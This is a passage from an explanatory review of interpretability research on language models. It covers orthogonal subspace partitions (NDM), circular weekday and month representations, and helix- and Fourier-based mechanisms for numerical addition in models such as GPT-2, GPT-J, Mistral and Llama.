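G is 0 when the effect is spread evenly over all the subspaces, 0.5 when it is spread evenly over half of them, and 1 − 1/S when one subspace has the entire effect, which is 0.92 for 13 subspaces. Huang and Hahn considered values above 0.6 satisfactory after inspecting some raw results. In the test on years, G was 0.72. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

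A partition could score well simply because one subspace contains everything, or most of the variance. Huang and Hahn therefore also calculated G after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. Averaged over five tests and three versions of G, NDM scored 0.71. The best baseline, which built orthogonal subspaces from clusters of SAE latents, following Engels and colleagues, scored 0.56. Partitions based on principal components scored 0.38 or less, and a random rotation scored 0.21.

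The lead comes almost entirely from the two corrections. Without them, the two methods are about equal:

| Information | Layer | NDM | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The repeated name | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The uncorrected averages are 0.69 for NDM and 0.68 for the SAE clusters. Dividing by dimension gives 0.71 for NDM and 0.42 for the SAE clusters. The clusters therefore also concentrate the effects, but tend to do so in larger subspaces. NDM scored lower in three of the 15 comparisons: both uncorrected results for layer 8 in the table, and the variance-corrected result for the position of the repeated name in that layer (0.38 against 0.54).

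NDM trains without labels, but Huang and Hahn chose its settings by their scores on these same five tests. This probably inflates the 0.71 a little, but it does not explain the lead, because 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above 0.56, with a median of 0.63, and they picked the baseline's settings in the same way. The choice of text made a larger difference. The best score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they collected activations on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of on a more varied collection. They suspect the variety helped. As with the indices of Engels and colleagues, the division depends on the data as well as the network.

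### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took one activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then looked for what the corresponding texts had in common. For the token "a" in a passage about software licences, the matches in one subspace were all the token "a". In a second subspace the matches followed "under", in a third they were at about position 118 in their texts, and in a fourth they came from texts about licences and permissions.

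Each subspace mostly represented the same kind of content across inputs. Of the 11 subspaces at layer 4, five represented the most recent few tokens in slightly different ways, and together they took up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Three others represented the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Another represented repetition when the current token was less common and had occurred before. Otherwise it represented the token itself, perhaps because NDM had failed to separate two variables.

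The last two subspaces had no clear interpretation. In one of them, nearly all activations pointed the same way and differed only in length, which was usually between 10 and 50 but about 2,000 for the end-of-text token. In the test on the position of the repeated name, a similar subspace at layer 8 had the largest effect, about three times the next largest. A subspace can therefore affect the output even when the texts that activate it suggest no meaning.

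### Stored knowledge against the prompt

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and one of Gemma-2-2B. They had no detailed circuits available for these models, so they wrote prompts in which two sources of information conflict. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later repeat the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from what it learned in training.

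Huang and Hahn disrupted this in two ways. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the stored knowledge but leaves the false statement usable. Replacing only the first mention keeps the stored knowledge but makes the false statement about someone else. Qwen originally gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn patched one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from the version with both mentions replaced, the figure rose to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the other version hardly changed the answers. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. In the baseline partitions, subspaces that responded to one disruption tended to respond to the other.

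The result suggests, but does not establish, that one subspace contains stored knowledge and the other contains the prompt's claim. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace might instead carry supporting information, such as the fact that a name has appeared before. They also tried several settings for each model and kept the best. More generally, patching a subspace may not show that the model normally uses it, though they argue that low dependence between subspaces makes misleading results less likely.

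### How many perpendicular subspaces are enough?

A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 384 perpendicular planes. The multidimensional superposition hypothesis allows far more, because it requires them to be only *almost* perpendicular. NDM can still accommodate a large number of features by letting mutually exclusive ones share a subspace. For example, the tens of thousands of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary can share one, since only one of them is the current token. But NDM cannot give separate subspaces to more than 768 properties that vary independently.

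Most properties a language model might represent are rare, and rare properties can be independent without excluding each other. For example, a text may mention a court case, a recipe, both or neither. If a network stores such features in overlapping directions, no orthogonal partition can separate them all, and NDM has to merge them or leave each spread over several subspaces. In the toy networks, features from different groups were no longer quite perpendicular when each group was inactive on 75% of inputs. With four groups in only ten dimensions, the two larger groups overlapped and the network failed to reconstruct 17% of the variance.

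Perpendicular subspaces therefore seem most plausible for a few properties that are nearly always present, such as the current token, the position and the topic. This matches NDM's results on GPT-2. But SAEs for language models usually have dozens of active latents per token, and even if several of these belong to one feature, 11 subspaces are probably too few for each to hold only one feature at a time. I suspect that many of the subspaces contain a common variable along with some rarer features in superposition.

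*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) provides evidence for the favourable case. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated in parallel. Each token represented a combination of five outputs, one per process, but nothing in the tokens revealed this. Tracking all the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total. After training, about 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the network's activations, and the planes for different processes were nearly perpendicular. The activations stayed close to this arrangement even when the researchers replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones, which meant that separate tracking lost some information.

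However, all five processes were active at every token, and the residual stream had 120 dimensions for a representation that needed about ten. The experiment supports perpendicular subspaces when there are plenty of dimensions, but it cannot show what happens when thousands of rare features have to share limited dimensions. Shai and colleagues also found the planes by varying one known process at a time. They did not test NDM, and they say that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

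The mixture of factor analyzers avoids the limit on the number of subspaces because its subspaces need not be perpendicular. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that the method scales to thousands of subspaces. The drawback is again that each activation belongs to a single region, whereas NDM describes the same token by its identity, position and topic at once.

### A group of features or one irreducible feature?

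Huang and Hahn suggest that each feature group can be thought of as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because its members depend on one another and are independent of other groups. This dependence means the group is not separable, but it could still be a mixture, which the definition also rules out. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as an example of a mixture, and dog breeds are a group of mutually exclusive features.

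Suppose a network represents two equally common breeds on perpendicular axes, with varying strength. Exactly one coordinate is nonzero at a time, so the coordinates share one bit of mutual information. This dependence is a reason to keep the breeds in one subspace under NDM, but a reason to count them as two features under the mixture condition.

Whether a feature counts as reducible can also depend on how many dimensions the network has. Three mutually exclusive features spaced 120° apart in a plane do not fit on two perpendicular lines, so they form an irreducible feature by the verbal description of a mixture, although they are still a mixture by the weaker formula. A network with a spare third dimension could put them at right angles, which would make them reducible without changing their meaning. In the toy network with four groups, raising the number of dimensions from 12 to 16 made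 features within the same group closer to perpendicular.

NDM also keeps distinct properties together if they predict each other well. The Nobel Prize prompts use a data set that other researchers built to test whether a method can separate attributes such as a city's country and continent. Huang and Hahn did not use it for that test because these attributes share so much information that a network might not separate them. Even if the network did, NDM might merge them.

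I think the two notions describe units at different levels. "Tuesday" and "poodle" cannot both be the current token, so an ideal NDM partition would put weekdays and dog breeds in the same subspace for the current token. Engels and colleagues would count the circle of weekdays as one of many features inside that subspace. NDM could not isolate the circle in GPT-2 because it started with 32-dimensional subspaces and can only merge them. Huang and Hahn expect that smaller starting sizes would reveal finer variables, but they lacked the computing power to explore this extensively.

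They also propose a hierarchy in which subspaces split into smaller, less independent ones. For the lowest level, they consider training a separate SAE in each subspace, with only one latent active at a time, and expect its latents to be cluster centres. For weekdays, this would again give seven separate directions. Allowing one active block instead of one active latent could keep the circle whole, if the subspace contains only one feature at a time.

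## Do language models compute with circles for weekdays and months?

A model's activations may arrange the days of the week in a circle without the model ever using that circle. To test this, Engels and colleagues asked models questions about days and months, changed the activations' position on the circle, and checked whether the answers changed too.

Clustering SAE latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and layer 8 of Mistral 7B revealed the circles. In Mistral 7B's weekday circle, "weekend" has its own position between Saturday and Sunday.

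These circles form a cone once intensity is included, but even that description may be too simple. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) rescaled Mistral's weekday and month vectors to length one, which removes differences in intensity and would turn a regular cone into a flat circle. Both loops still bent through a third dimension, which the original two-dimensional plots had hidden. They also replotted GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century, which the earlier paper had described as a third circle. In three dimensions, the years formed a winding curve, and their positions along it matched their order almost perfectly.

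### Two calendar tasks

The questions had the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 weekday questions, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144 month questions. Engels and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
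|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at arithmetic with them, so finding a circle does not show that a model can compute with it. The two larger models failed at plain modular addition such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so what they have learned seems to be specific to weekdays and months.

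Most of Mistral's wrong answers were one day or one month too early, including 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of its 19 wrong months. It also failed all seven questions about a duration of seven days, where the answer is the starting day. A model that moved around an ordered circle and stopped slightly short would make such mistakes, but so would one that counted the starting day as day one. Llama's 20 wrong weekdays were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which suggests a bias toward certain answers more than a misplaced step around the circle.

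### Writing another day into the plane

In the question about two days from Monday, the activation at the token "Monday" should contain the starting day. Engels and colleagues collected the activations at this token across prompts, reduced them to their first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a circle:

P W x ≈ (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here x is the activation, W is the matrix whose five rows are the principal components, and P is the fitted map. The number α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. For months, 12 replaces 7. The researchers call P a circular probe. They used only five components to avoid overfitting. A linear map can send seven linearly independent vectors to any seven points, so a probe that used every dimension could place the weekdays around a circle in any order.

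To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (c(α′) − P W x̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and c(α′) is Thursday's point on the circle. The pseudoinverse P⁺ finds the smallest change in the five components that produces the desired change in the probe's two outputs. (The formula in the paper omits P W from the last term, but the dimensions do not match without it.) The probe then reads exactly Thursday's point from x*. Everything else in the activation is an average over prompts, so nothing specific to Monday remains at this token. The model can still read the duration from the token "Two".

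The researchers repeated this for every question and every other possible starting day or month, which took 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. Each time, they took the score of the original answer and subtracted the score of the answer that fits the new starting point. A negative difference means the model now scores the new answer higher.

In the early layers of both larger models, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the new day or month. The effect was clearest for weekdays. The effect weakened at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so changing the activation at "Monday" after that is too late to change the answer.

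Setting the two coordinates in the circle's plane also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components with those from a prompt with the new day, even though the plane lies within those components. The five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of Monday, while the circular intervention removed them by averaging. Its advantage therefore probably comes from removing competing information, which would mean that the five components do not hold everything the model has stored about the day. The experiment shows that a point in the plane is enough to set the starting day when nothing contradicts it, but not that the model normally relies on the plane alone.

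### Does the model read the angle?

The seven weekday points cover only a few places in the plane, so Engels and colleagues also tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii between 0 and 2, in layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They recorded which day the model answered for durations of two to five days, and concluded that the angle encodes the starting day. If so, neither coordinate of the plane has this information on its own, as expected of an irreducible feature.

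The sweep doesn't show whether the positions between two days mean anything. The model has to answer with one of seven days, so every angle produces some day. The map would look much the same whether the model treated the circle as continuous time or assigned each point to the nearest of seven rays.

In Mistral 7B, "very early" and "very late" shifted activations towards neighbouring days, but the researchers plotted these activations without intervening on them, so the shifts don't settle the question either. The plots are also from layer 30 of 32, well after the layers in which the starting day's activation affected the answers. Since Gupta and colleagues' interventions at angles between days had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the angle currently looks more like a label for one of seven days than a continuous measure of time.

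### A plane found without the task

Another weakness of the circular probe is that it learned its plane from the same kind of prompt that the experiment used to test it, so it could have picked up something peculiar to those prompts. The SAE's plane does not have this problem, because the SAE learned its directions from general text. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's activations for the weekday questions onto the SAE's plane, found that they formed a circle there too, and fitted a second probe within that plane.

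In layer 8, the SAE plane was slightly less effective than the ordinary probe, with an average score difference of −2.01 against −2.58. The researchers then used both layer-8 probes, unchanged, in layer 6. The SAE plane gave −2.32, but the ordinary probe gave 0.029, which is so close to zero that, on average, the model favoured neither the old answer nor the new one. Apparently, the averaging had erased the old day, but the probe had failed to insert the new one.

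The SAE may have found directions that persist from layer to layer, while a probe fitted to 49 short prompts may also have used directions that correlate with the weekday only in layer 8. This result is encouraging for methods that search for subspaces without a task in mind, though it comes from one SAE and one set of questions.

### From the starting day to the answer

Engels and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual components between prompts to locate the calculation. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The starting day or month and the duration first pass through MLPs at their own tokens. Attention heads then copy these two inputs to the last token, where later MLPs process them. In Llama's month task, the answer forms around layers 20 to 25. Before layer 25, the outputs of the most important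 heads depended on the two inputs, and the answer explained almost none of the remaining variation. So the heads seem to move the inputs to the last token, where the MLPs compute the answer.

The answer also lies on a circle, though this is not visible in the main principal components of the last token's activations. The researchers fitted the activations in layer 25 of Mistral 7B with 14 yes-or-no variables, one for each starting day and one for each duration, and subtracted the fit. This removes anything that depends only on the starting day or only on the duration, but keeps anything that depends on their sum. In the first two principal components of the remainder, the answers formed a clear circle. If each answer had its own perpendicular direction of equal strength, no two components would stand out and there would be no reason to expect the days to appear in order.

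Two circles, one for the question and one for the answer, suggest that the model adds angles, as small networks trained on modular addition do. But the researchers did not intervene on the answer's circle or work out what the MLPs calculate. An MLP could instead look up each combination of starting day and duration in something like a table, then output a point on the second circle. There is fairly strong evidence that Mistral and Llama can read the starting day from a plane, but much weaker evidence that they rotate it.

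### Presence and position

Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks from SASA, their block-sparse autoencoder, to intervene on calendar concepts in Mistral 7B. They trained SASA on layer 8 with 4,096 blocks of eight directions. For months and for weekdays, they selected the block whose norm best separated the relevant names from other tokens. Each prompt was a sentence followed by the same sentence without its last word, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at "Monday" and summed the model's next-word probabilities for all seven weekdays.

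Removing the part of the activation inside the month block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace changed nothing, but this is a weak control because eight dimensions are only 0.2% of Mistral's 4,096. Subtracting a random vector as long as the removed part is a more convincing control, and it left the probabilities at 86.2% for months and 89.7% for weekdays. Removing the other concept's block also had little effect.

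In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name with a noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution on month or weekday names. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Even in sentences that call for a weekday, adding the average contribution for months raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%.

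These results measure whether the concept is present, not where it is on the circle. An intervention that turned every Monday into a Thursday would leave the total probability of weekday names unchanged. The added vector is an average over different names, so if the names are evenly spaced around a circle, their positions cancel out. The part that all the names share remains, and it probably lies close to the cone's intensity axis. Removing a block removes both this shared part and the circle, so we can't attribute the drop to the circle. A single direction representing "some month" could produce much the same numbers.

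Dalili and Mahdavi also report that moving Mistral's activation around the ring of days or months changes its calendar predictions. This tests the effect of position on the ring, but their detailed measurements are all of removal and addition.

### Why do the circles form?

If GPT-2 cannot use its circles to answer calendar questions, something other than calendar arithmetic must have produced them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* starts from the observation that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the number of months between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

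Suppose we record the association between every pair of words in a cycle of n words as a matrix, and give each word a vector so that the dot products match the matrix. (Simple word embedding models do roughly this.) If the association c(j) depends only on the number of steps j between two words, the natural coordinates of word m are waves around the cycle:

cos(2πkm/n) and sin(2πkm/n), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

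The strength of each wave is

λₖ = Σⱼ c(j) cos(2πkj/n)

where j runs once around the cycle. The wave with k = 0 is the same for every word. The two waves with k = 1 put the words on a circle in order, and those with k = 2 form a loop that goes round twice.

For example, let each weekday have an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring day and 0 with the rest. Then λ₀ is 2, λ₁ is 1.62, λ₂ is 0.78 and λ₃ is 0.10. Excluding the component that all days share, the simple circle accounts for 65% of the variance and the double loop for 31%. The circle is therefore strongest even though the calculation includes no reward for arithmetic with days. The weaker double loop would appear as a bend in further dimensions, which might be part of what Modell and his co-authors saw in Mistral.

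The paper proves its result for word embedding models and reports that the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. It also proves that a hidden variable behind the co-occurrences, such as the time of year, is enough to explain why the circle remains when month names no longer occur together.

Modell and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask what shape a feature must have if similar values have similar vectors. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days from one to another. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction, that the correspondence is continuous, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values is a decreasing function g of their squared distance d². For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two vectors is

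2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

when d is small. Every small step in the feature therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long on the manifold. Adding up the steps, distances along the manifold reproduce the feature's own distances, however much the manifold bends. A cyclic feature has to form a closed loop, but the loop need not be a flat circle.

They did not test this on weekdays. For dates of the year, they used a text embedding model from OpenAI, and distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For years in GPT-2, the number of years between two dates fitted badly, so they tried the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, which gave a correlation of 0.99. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any smooth curve will fit *some* definition of distance, and they chose this one after the obvious one fitted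 badly.

The same researchers suggest that manifolds bend because this lets the next layer compute more with a single linear step. On a flat circle of months, a linear step can only produce a wave with one peak a year. Adding a cut-off lets it separate winter from summer, but not pick out the months with 31 days, because a straight line divides the circle into two unbroken arcs and those months are scattered around the circle. If the loop also bends through enough extra dimensions, a linear step with a cut-off can pick them out. This is compatible with the statistical explanation, since training could strengthen whichever higher-frequency waves are useful. The bends seem to matter little for the calendar questions, though, because a point on a flat circle worked almost as well as the whole activation.

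## How do language models represent and add numbers?

The idea that a model might add by rotating around a circle comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method one such network uses, now known as the clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then described a second algorithm in very similar networks. Language models also represent numbers on circles, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around.

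### The clock and the pizza

Both algorithms place a number a at the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, where k is a multiple of 2π/p and p is the modulus. A network uses a handful of different values of k. The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers:

cos k(a + b) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

sin k(a + b) = sin ka cos kb + cos ka sin kb

This gives the point at angle k(a + b). The network then scores each possible answer c by cos k(a + b − c), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.

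The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the average as

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

An MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the score becomes |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos k(a + b − c). When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is zero, which makes the first factor zero. The circle then contributes nothing to the score, and the network has to rely on other values of k.

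Finding circles in a network does not show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Networks switch sharply between the two as their width and attention strength change, and they often run several imperfect versions of Pizza in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number's remainders on division by several numbers, no two of which share a factor, determine it up to multiples of the divisors' product. In a network with modulus 59, for example, neurons that are active at *a* are also active at about *a* ± 4. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a roughly evenly spaced set, and together the groups leave one answer.

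### A line and four circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each of these numbers from 0 to 99 is a single token in all three models.

The researchers first took GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose in an almost straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation h at the token of a number a:

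h(a) ≈ C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while moving along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and still call the result a helix. They chose 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10. B(a) has nine entries, but the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the helix needs only eight dimensions. They found the matrix C by reducing the activations to 100 principal components and using linear regression.

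To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's vector for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J's best layer, the real activation raised the score by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the first nine principal components of the real activation by 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest. Erasing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as erasing the whole activation.

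This is strong evidence that the helix matters for addition, but the helix does not describe everything the model stores about a number. The principal components did better than the helix when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0.

### Adding 36 and 59

On the circle with period 10, each step of one is 36°. The number 36 has last digit 6 and sits at 216°, and 59 has last digit 9 and sits at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of the digit 5. The other circles work the same way:

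| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Period 100 would be enough on its own in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The shorter periods widen the gap between their scores. Suppose the model scores each answer c by adding up cos(2π(95 − c)/T) over the four periods. With period 100 alone, 95 scores only 0.002 higher than 94. With all four, 95 scores 4 and 94 scores 1.12, a gap of 2.88.

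None of the four circles can separate 95 from 195, which also scores 4. The linear term has to separate them, and it needs to be accurate only to within about 50. It could not add the numbers by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number activations (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

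Among numbers below or just above 100, the closest wrong answers in the same calculation are 85 and 105, each with a score of 3.81. This fits GPT-J's mistakes, since its wrong numerical answers are ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The researchers checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. They instead attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer.

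Longer numbers take several tokens and bring other problems. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Wen and colleagues on long additions, such as ten-digit ones. Models tend to make off-by-one errors in these additions because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

### Heads, MLPs and neurons

GPT-J first represents a and b as helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the scores of answers.

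The evidence comes from patching each kind of component. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them carry the helices for a and b, five write the a + b helix towards the output, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' effect. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the sums when the others are held at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to these neurons as waves in a, b and a + b with the same four periods, and the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

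They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplications that define it. We would also expect a helix for a + b at the last token if the model used the pizza algorithm or some other method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the a + b helix explained less of the last token's effect than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had earlier found a different division of labour between MLPs and attention layers in GPT-2-XL, which they fine-tuned until it solved 99.7% of their additions. A Fourier feature is a part of the activation that varies periodically with the number. They removed either long waves or short ones (periods of about ten or less) from the outputs of the MLPs or the attention layers. Removing long waves from the MLP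 outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing short waves from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing short waves from the MLP outputs or long waves from the attention outputs hardly affected accuracy.

In that model, the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention does much of the computation for the last digit. GPT-J's MLPs seem to do both. The difference could come from fine-tuning, the choice of model, or the different measurements the two studies used. In both studies, long periods give a rough answer and short ones make it more precise.

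### A peak in the spectrum is not a circle

Zhou and colleagues traced the short waves to pretraining on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL they trained from scratch on addition alone had no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a network can have these waves even when a linear classifier can't read a number's remainder from it. The study found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including old word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. The researchers then trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear classifier could find each number's remainder on division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance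 and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer. It scored at chance for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

The reason is that a peak measures only how far apart the groups are on average. Take N numbers, where N is a multiple of the period T, and sort them by their remainder. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of the group with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. If Φ is the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers, then

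Φ/N = (1/T) Σᵣ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

The formula leaves out how much the numbers within a group differ. If they vary widely along the directions in which the group averages differ, the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them. In the LSTM, this variation obscured the pattern. Showing that a model has a usable number circle therefore requires a test like the patching in GPT-J, not just a Fourier plot.

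### Digits, heuristics and lookup tables

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes a separate circle for each digit of a number. Levy and Geva fitted circular probes to activations for numbers up to 2,000 and recovered all the digits correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. The result does not simply reflect how the models split up text, because Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time while Llama reads up to three digits as one token.

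The circle for the last digit is the same as the one with period 10. The circle for the tens digit is close to the one with period 100, but its angle jumps by 36° at each new ten instead of increasing by 3.6° with each number. The angles for a number on these two circles differ by at most 32.4°. If we turn one circle by 16.2°, every number is within 16.2° of its own tens digit and at least 19.8° from any other, so a probe could read the tens digit from the circle with period 100. But a number such as 39 would be only 1.8° from being misread. Probe accuracy above 90% suggests either very little noise or a sharper code for digits that the helix formula doesn't include.

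Levy and Geva also gave Llama 3 8B sums of the form x + 0 and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should add or subtract 5. The output was exactly right 10 to 15% of the time, although about half of the outputs were close, for instance off by one in that digit. The helix may explain the errors in the last digit. Changing a 3 to an 8 also makes an odd number even, but the intervention may leave the period-2 direction at "odd". If periods 2, 5 and 10 had equal weights, the digits 7 and 9 would then each score 2.12, while the intended 8 would score 1.

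In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. In Llama 3 8B, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule like these. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and affected other sums less. They regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism.

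*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports something similar in the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, one feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, this gives the last digit like an entry in an addition table, without any visible rotation.

This appearance could come partly from the method. The features in that paper are single units of a learned dictionary, like SAE latents. If the model did rotate a circle, the dictionary would have to cover the pairs of input digits with many small units, each of which would look like an entry in a table.

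### One set of neurons for sums and months

The best evidence on how these accounts fit together comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from this question into a plain addition prompt at layer 18, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which fits a code whose longest period is 100. When the model got a month wrong, the copied subspace still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. Circles for the resulting day or month appeared reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, so the model does not seem to add by rotating the calendar circles.

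Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total. Disabling them lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the clusters write to perpendicular subspaces.

A neuron in this model multiplies two factors that it computes from the activation. For one period-5 neuron, in questions about hours, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds to a particular combination of inputs, like a heuristic or a table entry. But its output is a vector in the period-5 plane. When Feucht and colleagues added the output vectors of all neurons in a cluster, the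 total pointed at the correct remainder of the sum.

The heuristics and the circles seem to describe the same computation at different levels, at least in this model. A single neuron follows a simple rule, and a cluster of neurons produces the angle that a rotation would give. The clock's formula also requires multiplying a function of one number by a function of the other. However, in plain addition, both factors of every neuron depended on both numbers, so the separation was less clean than for hours. The researchers also had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers by setting the angles directly, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

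### One irreducible feature or several circles?

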